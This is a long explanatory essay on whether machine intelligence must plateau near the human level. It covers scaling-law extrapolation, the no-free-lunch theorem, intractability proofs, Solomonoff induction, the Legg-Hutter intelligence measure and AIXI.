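Faulty answer keys can also make systems look better than they are. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are all ImageNet categories too. A classifier that chose without bias among the correct labels would match the key about 30% of the time. Two of the best models matched it 71% of the time, so they must have learned the labelling habits of whoever made the key. Beyer and colleagues found that genuine mistakes had become rarer as models improved, but part of the recent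 gain in scores came from imitating such habits.

Errors in training labels do not necessarily limit a learner either. If one in ten pictures of cats has a random wrong label, "cat" is still by far the most common label for such pictures, and a learner with enough examples will get cats right. Random errors cancel out this way, but consistent errors, such as the recurring ones in ImageNet's labels, do not. Still, the two best models had learned partly from ImageNet's flawed labels and became more accurate than those labels, which is evidence against the idea that a machine trained on human answers can never do better than them.

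### Diminishing returns

The skeptic has a good argument even without a claim about the height of the floor, because progress requires very large increases in computation long before the floor. To halve both reducible terms with the 2022 constants, a developer needs about 8 times as many parameters and 12 times as much text. Computation is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so it grows about 90-fold, or about 50-fold with the 2024 constants. The next halving multiplies computation by the same factor, so two halvings take between 2,400 and 8,300 times the original amount.

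Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, conclude that even a company that scales up its models exponentially faster than others will eventually have little advantage in capability. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that, at large scales, each tenfold increase in computation adds only one or two percentage points to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and that these scores will level off near 95%.

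Each equal improvement takes more resources than the last, and Kaplan and colleagues already wrote of diminishing returns in 2020. But under a power law, loss never stops falling toward the floor. Each tenfold increase in data removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss, however many came before. That share is about half in a fit reported in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026). Because returns have diminished all along, a short note titled *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* proposes keeping the phrase for models that do worse than the known power laws predict.

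Another weakness of the forecast for MMLU-Pro is that percentages have to flatten as they approach 100, as Ord's example of reliability showed, and errors in an answer key can make them flatten earlier. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the objective stays fixed at predicting the next token of the same kind of text. This leaves out the later stage of training, in which developers reward good attempts at tasks.

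Progress could still stop in practice if it required too many resources. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that to keep progress steady, developers must keep finding ways to get more useful computation from the same chips, energy and money. If they stopped finding them, models might stall with their error still well above the floor, because of limited resources rather than a limit on learning.

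Scaling laws also become less certain the further they are extrapolated, though they work well over short distances. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), a study of an unusual type of network, predicted a loss of 2.74 nats for a model trained with ten times the computation of any model used to fit the law, and measured 2.76. A revised formula in *Skaling* (2026) mostly extrapolates with smaller errors than the 2022 formula.

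The same data can support very different forecasts when a scaling curve is extended far beyond it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for every version of the 2022 formula that fitted them at least as well as the standard method's fit. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in each set. The computation a model would need to reach a given loss differed between these fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Uncertainty this large undermines a forecast of a plateau as much as a forecast of steady gains.

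## Impossibility theorems and general intelligence

A theorem could prove that machine intelligence will level off, which a curve fitted to past results cannot do, and skeptics have proposed some. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists dozens of theorems on the limits of AI. One of the oldest is Alan Turing's proof that no single program can determine whether any given program will ever stop running. This limit applies to every computer, however powerful, and as far as anyone knows to people too, so it is no reason to expect a ceiling near the human level.

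Two theorems bear more directly on learning. One concerns what a learner can do without assumptions, and the other how long learning takes. An argument based on either theorem is flawed if it would also rule out humans, since humans exist.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The sequence 2, 4, 6 illustrated that data alone cannot determine what comes next. David Wolpert proved a theorem to this effect in 1996. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, each with one of k labels. A learner is given the correct labels of some inputs and predicts the labels of the others. Its accuracy on the unseen inputs, averaged equally over every possible way of labelling them, is 1/k, whatever method it uses. With two labels, that is 50%, the same as for random guessing.

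A small case is easy to check by hand. A box holds five numbered balls, each black or white, and balls 1 and 2 are found to be black. Three learners predict the colours of balls 3, 4 and 5. The first assumes that the colour stays the same and predicts black for all three. The second assumes that the colour changes and predicts white for all three. The third assumes that colours alternate in pairs, so it predicts white, white, black. The table gives each learner's number of correct predictions for the eight possible colourings of those three balls.

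| Actual colours of balls 3, 4, 5 | More of the same | A change | Alternating pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| black, black, black | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| black, black, white | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| black, white, black | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| black, white, white | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| white, black, black | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| white, black, white | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| white, white, black | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| white, white, white | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

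The totals must be equal because each ball is black in four of the eight rows and white in the other four, so either prediction for it is right four times. The same reasoning works for any number of unseen balls.

In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready published a similar theorem about search. Suppose each of three boxes either holds a coin or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. Whatever order a searcher opens the boxes in, the first box reveals a coin in four of the arrangements. After two boxes, the searcher has found at least one coin in six arrangements, and after three boxes, in seven. No strategy for choosing the next box does better, provided that every arrangement counts equally.

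*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an essay from an online forum, dismisses such theorems as uninteresting because an intelligence needs to do well in most environments, not all. This is slightly hasty, because each learner in the table gets at least two balls right in exactly half of the rows, so none does well in most of them either. A learner can succeed only if the environments it meets are an unrepresentative sample of the conceivable ones.

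In the real world, some labellings are more likely than others. Counting every labelling equally means assuming that the balls already seen carry no information about the rest, so that after a thousand black balls, the next is as likely to be white as black. If the world worked like that, a learner would have less than a 1 in 10⁸⁸ chance of getting more than 51% of a million unseen two-way cases right. Spam filters do better than 51% every day, so the sorting of emails into spam and non-spam is clearly not a random pick from all possible labellings.

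Real data differ from most possible data partly in being simpler. Fewer than one labelling in 10²⁹ fits in a file at least 100 bits shorter than a plain list of its labels, because there are far fewer short files than long ones. Yet a single line of code can label a million numbers as odd or even. The bound that Wilson cites gives a good guarantee to models that compress well, so it would be useless if all possible labellings were equally likely. Many real data sets have short descriptions, and a learner that prefers simple explanations can exploit this.

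The theorem does set a ceiling common to all learners, which premise 3 of the skeptics' argument requires. But that ceiling is no better than guessing. If it applied to the problems people care about, no human could do better than guess at them.

### Chollet's argument

Two years before defining intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, Chollet used the theorem in a 2017 essay titled *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky quotes the argument at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded.)

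Chollet starts from the theorem that no problem-solving algorithm can outperform chance across all possible problems. He concludes that if intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, it makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He adds that every intelligent system we know is highly specialised. A Go program is specialised in Go, an octopus in being an octopus and a human in being human.

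Some human specialisation is inborn. A baby's brain comes prepared for hands that grab and a mouth that sucks, and Chollet doubts it could learn to control an octopus's body. Upbringing also matters, since children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence. Chollet concludes that general intelligence does not exist, and that nobody can make a mind arbitrarily more intelligent just by improving its brain. Its senses, body and environment would have to develop too.

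Much of this is reasonable, but the theorem does not justify the step to "a specific problem". A method that cannot beat chance on all conceivable problems may still work on a huge variety of them. Yudkowsky's example is that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, although neither species evolved there. The Moon differs from the savannah in many ways, but human learning requires little more than that past experience be a guide to the future, which is true in both places.

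Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Yudkowsky quotes, called the theorem a trivial statement that nothing beats brute-force search on random instances of a problem. He wrote that citing it to establish the limits of AI "is not a promising sign".

### A ladder of predictors

Yudkowsky's main reply is that some learners can handle a wider range of orderly environments than others. His example is a series of increasingly general methods for predicting a sequence of heads and tails.

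On the lowest rung is a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is unbeatable if the coin really does land heads 73% of the time, and it never learns anything. The next rung is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the first toss and 5/6 after four heads in a row. It adapts to any bias in the coin but ignores the order of the tosses. If heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, its probability of heads approaches 1/3, whereas a person soon knows what comes next. Humans are therefore on a higher rung. The top rung is Solomonoff induction, an ideal, uncomputable method that weights every computable explanation by its simplicity.

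Loss in bits shows how much worse prediction gets with each step up the ladder. A simple pattern-spotting program stands in for the human. It gives half its initial weight to Laplace's rule and half to repeating patterns, with more weight on shorter patterns. The table gives the average total loss over 1,000 tosses, so lower is better.

| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | Heads, tails, tails repeated | Fair coin |
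|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 73% | 841 | 1,789 | 1,410 | 1,172 |
| Laplace's rule | 846 | 371 | 924 | 1,004 |
| Pattern-spotter | 847 | 372 | 7 | 1,005 |

The pattern-spotter loses about 6 bits more than the specialist on the specialist's own coin, and about 5 bits more than the 50% rule on a fair coin, but it saves more than 900 bits on the repeating pattern. The no-free-lunch theorem still holds, because the 50% rule has the lowest average loss over all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. But almost all of those sequences look like fair coin tosses, and the pattern-spotter, though more general, does hardly any worse on them.

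In the octopus example, the part of the brain that controls movement might likewise resemble the fixed 73% rule and be unable to adapt to eight arms. Or it might resemble a Laplace predictor that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. That predictor's first estimate is also 73%, but after a thousand tosses of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, its estimate falls to about 13%. A learner can overcome strong initial expectations. As Yudkowsky points out, needing some experience does not imply needing a lot of it.

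The ladder answers Chollet's use of the theorem because it gives a clear sense in which one learner is more general than another. An argument that no machine could be more generally intelligent than a human would also imply that a human is not more generally intelligent than an octopus. But this does not mean that anyone can build a machine much higher up the ladder. No computer can run the method on the top rung, and the theorem does not show how far below it a practical machine would have to stop.

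### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

The dispute resumed in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange that followed. LeCun objected that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, when humans are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. They are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

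Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He had in mind a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and he described both brains and today's large AI models as approximations of one. On chess, he was more impressed that brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all.

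LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely semantic, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. He conceded that the brain is a Turing machine in theory, but said that it is hopelessly inefficient at most computations and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions.

LeCun is right about the fraction, but the same is true of any physical device. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ ways to assign a yes or no to every combination of n yes-or-no inputs. Suppose that 10¹⁶ bits are enough to describe everything a brain can be wired to do. The brain could then represent every such function of 53 inputs, but not every function of 54. A machine with a hundred million times as many bits could represent every function of only 79 inputs. By this measure a superintelligence would also be ridiculously specialised, but it could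 still outperform people at everything they do.

Hassabis's sense of "general" has the opposite problem, because even a cheap laptop meets it. A laptop is an approximate Turing machine, so with unlimited memory and time it could in principle do whatever a brain or a superintelligence can. Neither man's definition distinguishes human-level intelligence from anything that might lie above it.

LeCun repeated the argument at a summit in India in February 2026, saying that people think they are general because they can imagine only problems they can understand (Hindustan Times, *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*). That month, he and three colleagues developed the case in a position paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They use the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions of general intelligence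 that cover every computable task. They explain the theorem by arguing that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist will beat it.

This point about trade-offs is sensible, but it is separate from the theorem, which doesn't involve energy and holds even for learners with unlimited resources. The trade-off also doesn't require separate machines. Goldfeder and colleagues write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry, but they accept that one system could match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one.

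They don't infer a ceiling at the human level either. They propose that researchers aim for AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also learn useful tasks that humans can't. Their chess example also counts against such a ceiling. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but they judge him bad at chess by any objective standard, because it's not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better.

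### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Hassabis claims that a system could learn anything computable "given enough time", but some problems would take longer than the age of the universe. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For an input of n = 100 bits, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

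In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that thinks and behaves like a human could exist. But they claim that no method can find such a program from data in a feasible amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect examples of situations and of what humans do in them, free of errors and bias, and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that chooses a suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance. If B is the set of all behaviours and B(s) is the set of those that humans might display in situation s, the program A must satisfy

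probability that A(s) is in B(s) ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε

The vertical bars mean the number of behaviours in a set, so the fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n, the number of bits that describe a situation. If one of two behaviours is suitable and the margin is 1/n, a program for 1,000-bit situations has to be right only 50.1% of the time. The method needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

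Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They prove it intractable by linking it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which gives examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit. It also guarantees that either a short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than chance. The task is to find out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, given standard assumptions in the field.

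Encryption helps explain why. Suppose a good cipher with a secret key produces the single bit from the string. Someone with the key can write a short program that predicts every bit, but the bits look random to anyone else.

The proof then goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours.
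3. Test the program it returns on fresh examples. A program that is right 55% of the time gets about 5,500 out of 10,000, while guessing gets about 5,000, give or take 50 or so.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. If it beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If none of them does, there almost certainly isn't one.

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out. So the fast method for AI-by-Learning cannot exist.

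Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades are astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" that appear human only until someone tests them rigorously, and expect errors to remain however much the systems improve.

### Whose data the proof is about

The weak point is the second step, which gives the method examples that need not have anything to do with people. The contradiction arises only if the method works on those examples as well. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the paper uses the same symbol for the distribution of human behaviour in its informal explanation and for any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw samples in its proof.

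The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every such distribution. Researchers have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn. The proof does not show whether human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

Guerzhoy shows how much the difference matters by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet photographs. The proof needs no other change, so it would also show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, which machines have been doing for years. It would even rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

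The mistake is like concluding that nobody can draw up a timetable for a particular school because scheduling problems are intractable in general. Some instances of an intractable problem are easy, and the general theorem does not show which ones.

One defence of the original claim is that human thought is unusually flexible. Van Rooij and colleagues note that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Human behaviour might therefore contain problems as hard as breaking a cipher. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, since their working memory is small. If they write down the steps and the steps are in the data, learning becomes easier. If the data leave out something essential, the task may become impossible but also uninteresting. For instance, neither a machine nor another human could learn to predict messages that someone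 encrypts with a secret random key.

A repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for inductive bias. Networks designed for images learn quickly from photographs because their built-in assumptions suit photographs, and some other design might suit human behaviour equally well. Nobody has proved that such a design exists, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable. But van Rooij and colleagues set out to prove that it is intractable, and their theorem does not establish this.

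*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts skeptical arguments by the kind of limit they depend on. Some imply that no computer could do the task, others that it would take too long, and others that the model cannot represent the solution. Surprisingly many are claims that a model could represent the solution but could not learn it from a feasible amount of data. These claims are mostly empirical, and no theorem supports them.

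### Would the theorem rule out humans?

Supporters of the intractability argument, unlike those of the no-free-lunch argument, can readily answer the objection that human brains already have general intelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that their result holds even if everything the human brain computes is tractable. A mind may be hard to find even if it is easy to run, just as an encryption key is hard to guess even though it is easy to use.

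Guerzhoy argues, however, that if no physical process can feasibly produce beings with human-level language, then their appearance on Earth was either an exponentially unlikely accident or a sign that the standard assumptions about intractability are wrong. Children raise a similar difficulty. They learn to behave like humans from a limited number of examples of human behaviour, presumably because evolution has given them a suitable inductive bias. A defender of the theorem can accept this, but must then explain why engineers could not give a machine a suitable bias too.

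The best reply for van Rooij and colleagues is probably that evolution never had to solve AI-by-Learning, which requires matching a given record of human behaviour. Evolution produced creatures that survived, and human behaviour is whatever one line of them happened to do. Matching a behaviour chosen in advance can be far harder than producing some behaviour that works.

With that answer, the theorem no longer rules out human intelligence, but it also becomes much less relevant to superintelligence. Evolution produced human intelligence without having to match a record of human behaviour, and a superintelligence would not have to match one either. The strongest chess programs win partly because they don't choose the moves a human would. Even a sound proof that machines cannot learn to imitate people would leave open how well machines could learn to solve problems in other ways.

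## The best possible learner

Solomonoff induction, the top rung of Yudkowsky's ladder, is the closest thing mathematics has to a perfect learner. If it sets a maximum for intelligence, all learners share a ceiling, as premise 3 requires, but that ceiling need not be near the human level.

### Programs as explanations

Ray Solomonoff published the method in 1964. It predicts the next bit in a sequence of 1s and 0s, a form into which people can convert any kind of data. It has four steps:

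1. Count every computer program as a possible explanation of the sequence.
2. Give a program that is L bits long a starting weight of 1/2ᴸ, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
3. Whenever a new bit arrives, drop the programs that output something different.
4. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that output a 1 next. Their share of the total weight is the predicted probability of a 1.

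*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains the weights with coin tosses. If someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of getting a particular program of L bits is 1/2ᴸ.

To keep the sums short, suppose only four programs exist, with the lengths in the table. The other columns give each program's share of the total weight.

| Output of the program | Length in bits | Share at the start | Share after 1, 1 | Share after 1, 1, 0 |
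|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 forever | 6 | 59% | 84% | 0 |
| 1, 0 repeated | 7 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 repeated | 9 | 7% | 11% | 100% |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 repeated | 10 | 4% | 5% | 0 |

After two 1s, the method gives another 1 a probability of 89%. If the next digit is 0 instead, it rules out the most probable program, and a longer one takes its place. With all possible programs included, the method would never give a prediction a probability of exactly 100%, because some longer programs print 1, 1, 0 and then continue in an unexpected way.

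Some explanations give only probabilities, for example that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The method multiplies the weight of such an explanation by the probability it gave to the bit that arrived. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, and a program is dropped when it gave that bit a probability of zero. Solomonoff induction differs from other Bayesian methods in its prior, which covers every computable explanation and favours short ones.

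### How much the ideal learner can get wrong

Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true source's probabilities. That program starts with a weight of 1/2ᴷ, so the method always gives the data at least 1/2ᴷ times the probability that the true source gives them. The method's total loss is therefore at most K bits higher than that of someone who knew the source exactly.

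Solomonoff's best-known result is about squared error, the square of the difference between the predicted probability of the next bit and the true one. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, gives it as

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

plus a constant that does not depend on the source. If the source takes 1,000 bits to describe, the right-hand side is about 347. The figure follows from the limit on loss. An extra loss of 1,000 bits is 693 nats, and in a two-way prediction the expected extra loss in nats is at least twice the squared error.

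This total covers an endless sequence. Predicting 50% when the true probability is 70% gives a squared error of 0.04, so the method makes errors that large at most about 8,700 times on average. If the source involves no chance, the method makes at most 1,000 wrong predictions, since each adds at least one bit of loss.

Even the ideal learner cannot remove irreducible error, and its guarantee is weak when the source is complicated. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than the number of predictions, the learner might get every prediction wrong.

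Solomonoff's result assumes that some program can compute the source's probabilities. No known law of physics violates this, but Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, considers it hard to judge whether all of nature is computable. Another version of the result drops the assumption and says that, on any sequence, the method's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of that predictor's program. If human brains are computable, this covers human predictors too. But if describing a brain takes 10¹⁶ bits, the ideal learner could fall 10¹⁶ bits behind a human without violating the guarantee.

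### Why no computer can run it

To carry out the third step, a computer would have to determine what every program outputs next. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps might be about to print a 0, or it might run forever without printing another bit. Turing's halting theorem rules out a general method for determining which.

A computer can still approximate the method by running more programs for longer. Its estimate of the total weight behind a sequence then rises towards the true value. But the computer can never determine how close the estimate is, because a short program that has not yet output the sequence may still do so and add a large weight.

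The method also depends on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. If a 500-bit interpreter can translate between two languages, a source that takes 1,000 bits in one takes at most 1,500 in the other. The limit on total squared error rises from 347 to 520, but it is still finite, so the average squared error over an endless sequence still falls to zero.

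But interpreters can be any length. For any string of bits, however complicated, somebody could design a language in which a one-bit program prints it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls this a philosophical nuisance that arises only in contrived cases, but concedes that nobody has rigorously defined which languages count as natural.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) combines the two problems. A defender can reply that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run, but no computable approximation behaves like the ideal method in the long run. The paper concludes that the method is either subjective or, because it can't be computed, useless as a guide to science or to designing AI. "Useless" seems too strong, since an unreachable standard can still show what better prediction would consist of. But the objection is fair against anyone who treats the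 ideal as a machine engineers could nearly build.

### Every computable predictor has a blind spot

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) that there is no best predictor among those that computers can run. In the paper, a predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, no matter how much time, memory and data it needs.

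Take any computable predictor and write down the opposite of its first prediction. Show it that bit, write down the opposite of its next prediction, and carry on forever. The predictor gets every bit of the resulting sequence wrong. Yet the sequence has a short description, namely the predictor's own program plus an instruction to flip each answer, so it is hardly more complex than the predictor. (The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the same kind of argument in 1963 against the idea of a universal formal method for learning from experience.)

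If a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, then the flipped sequence, which it fails to learn, must have a complexity of more than n bits. The predictor is about as complex as the flipped sequence, so its own complexity must be about n bits or more. When n is 1,000, the predictor needs 1,000 bits, give or take a constant, and Legg shows that about 1,021 bits plus a constant are enough.

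No predictor on this list is the best, because adding one rule can improve any of them. The new predictor follows the flipped sequence as long as the data match it and otherwise does what the old one did. It can learn every sequence the old predictor could, plus the flipped one.

This limits how simple a powerful learner can be, which is different from limiting its power. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of text, so the required complexity is no obstacle in practice. A simple predictor can also learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, one that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however complicated its beginning.

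The sequences that force a predictor to be complex also take an enormous amount of computation to produce. Legg proves that one short program can learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, which allows about 10⁹⁰ steps for the 300th bit. But that program is far too slow to use, because it has to run a vast number of other programs for every prediction. Any predictor fast enough to use has a flipped sequence that can be computed about as quickly as its predictions, and a slower or more complex predictor could learn that sequence.

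Legg's last theorem shows that once n exceeds a certain value, probably around 1,000, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n, even though such predictors exist. Legg infers that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. That would make powerful learners harder to understand but no less powerful.

### A score for intelligence

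Predicting well is only part of acting well. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expresses it as a number. An agent (anything that chooses actions) interacts with an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head is right half the time, and no agent can do better.

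The agent's score is

Υ = sum over all computable environments of (1/2ᴷ) × V

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score also lies between 0 and 1. As in Solomonoff induction, simpler environments get more weight.

The chess program Deep Blue scores very low because it can do only one thing. An agent that just keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation would score higher.

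AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score of any agent. It weights every computable environment, as Solomonoff induction weights explanations, and updates the weights with experience. Before each action, it calculates the expected reward of every possible way of continuing and takes the first action of the best one. Its score is still less than 1 because some environments never give a reward, whatever the agent does.

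No computer can run AIXI, but Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can score arbitrarily close to it. Suppose each reward counts 5% less than the one before. Rewards after the hundredth step then carry 0.6% of the total weight, so an agent that looked up AIXI's first 100 actions in a stored table would score within 0.006 of the maximum. The table would need about 10³⁰ entries, even if the environment could respond in only two ways at each step. It also follows that for every computable agent there is a better one, so none of them reaches the ceiling on their scores.

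Legg and Hutter accept that an agent with an absurdly large table would count as intelligent, because they measure what an agent can do, not how efficiently it does it. The maximum therefore ignores how much computation an agent needs, which may be the most important limit for a real machine. No one can calculate an agent's exact score either, and Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

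### Rigging the scale

The choice of programming language causes a bigger problem here than it does for prediction. Suppose there are only two environments, a simple copying game and chess. A generalist earns 0.9 in the copying game and 0.1 at chess, while a chess specialist earns 0 in the copying game and 1 at chess. In a language where the copying game takes 5 bits to describe and chess takes 15, the generalist scores about 900 times as much as the specialist. In a language with chess built in, where chess takes 5 bits and the copying game takes 15, the specialist scores about ten times as much as the generalist.

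Legg and Hutter knew that changing the language could change the ranking, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple languages. Leike and Hutter later showed that the effect can be severe. They imagine an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, such as doing nothing, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates from it. In a language where this environment has a very short program, AIXI starts out almost certain that it is in this environment. As long as doing nothing brings a little reward, AIXI does nothing, and so never gets any evidence that deviating is safe.

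Solomonoff induction cannot get stuck like this, because it receives the next bit whatever it predicts. Changing its language therefore adds only a fixed number of errors, but AIXI has no such guarantee. A version of AIXI that uses a rigged language can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured in an ordinary one. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum in some language. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

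They regard the rigged languages as unnatural. Allowing only languages that are easy to translate into a standard one could exclude them, but the result would then depend on which standard was chosen. Other critics object to favouring simple environments at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation.

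Every language has a maximum, but anyone who claims that humans are close to it has to say which language they mean and defend that choice.

### Bennett's alternative bound

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that the trouble with AIXI comes from the mistake of treating software as intelligent by itself. This makes no sense, according to Bennett, because what software does depends on the hardware that interprets it. Bennett compares the mistake to Descartes's view that the mind is a separate substance from the body, and instead proposes a limit on the intelligence of whole physical systems.

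In this theory, a system's vocabulary is the set of distinctions it can make. A policy is a rule that determines which outputs are acceptable for each input. The system should choose the "weakest" policy that fits the examples so far, meaning the policy that rules out the least.

For example, suppose a library visitor has looked at three shelves and learned that people may borrow only the red-labelled books on them. One policy is that people may borrow red-labelled books from these shelves and nothing from any other. Another is that they may borrow red-labelled books from any shelf. Both fit the examples, but the second is weaker and more likely to be useful on a fourth shelf.

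Bennett's upper bound combines the weakest correct policy with the vocabulary that leaves the most room for weak policies. Under the theory's assumptions, this combination gives the best chance of generalising from a few examples. Real systems can't reach the bound because their vocabularies are finite. Bennett concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed.

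That conclusion compares machines with AIXI, not with people. Humans can't reach the bound either, because a human brain and body can also make only finitely many distinctions, and the theory doesn't show whether humans or machines could get closer. The bound is on sample efficiency, so it would limit how few examples a machine needs, but it leaves open what the machine could do after seeing a great many.

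Assuming that all tasks in a vocabulary are equally likely avoids having to choose a programming language, but it is as unrealistic as counting all labellings equally in the no-free-lunch theorem.

### How close humans might be to the maximum

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses two games to examine whether a maximum level of intelligence would rule out an intelligence explosion. In a world where the only task is noughts and crosses, a program can learn a perfect strategy by playing against itself. Nothing can then be more intelligent than that program, and a faster computer would only play the same moves sooner.

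Chess has a perfect strategy too, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. But that search is far too large for any computer people could build, so chess programs can keep getting closer to the ceiling of perfect play without ever reaching it. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter for a perfect chess player, but probably not for a perfect Go player.

Whether that progress looks bounded depends on the scale. Suppose a chess program's score, I, rises steadily from 0 towards a perfect 1 over a year. Hutter considers measuring its intelligence by 1/(1 − I) instead, which is the formula behind Ord's tasks per mistake. On that scale, its intelligence grows without limit as the year ends. The program makes the same moves whichever scale is used, so an infinite value need not mean that its play has changed dramatically.

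Hutter finds the original scale more natural, since adding 0.001 to a score makes a program only slightly more intelligent. But he concedes that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide which ones survive or gain power. He compares this to races decided by split seconds, though he admits the analogy is weak.

The Legg-Hutter score gives very little weight to tasks that take many bits to describe, which is a stronger reason not to read too much into small differences in it. In a language without chess built in, the rules of chess take well over 100 bits, so chess contributes less than 1/2¹⁰⁰ to the total. If two agents were identical except that one played perfect chess and the other always lost, their scores would agree to about 30 decimal places. Many tasks people care about are at least as complicated to describe as chess, so a machine could be far better than humans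 at any one of them with almost no effect on its score.

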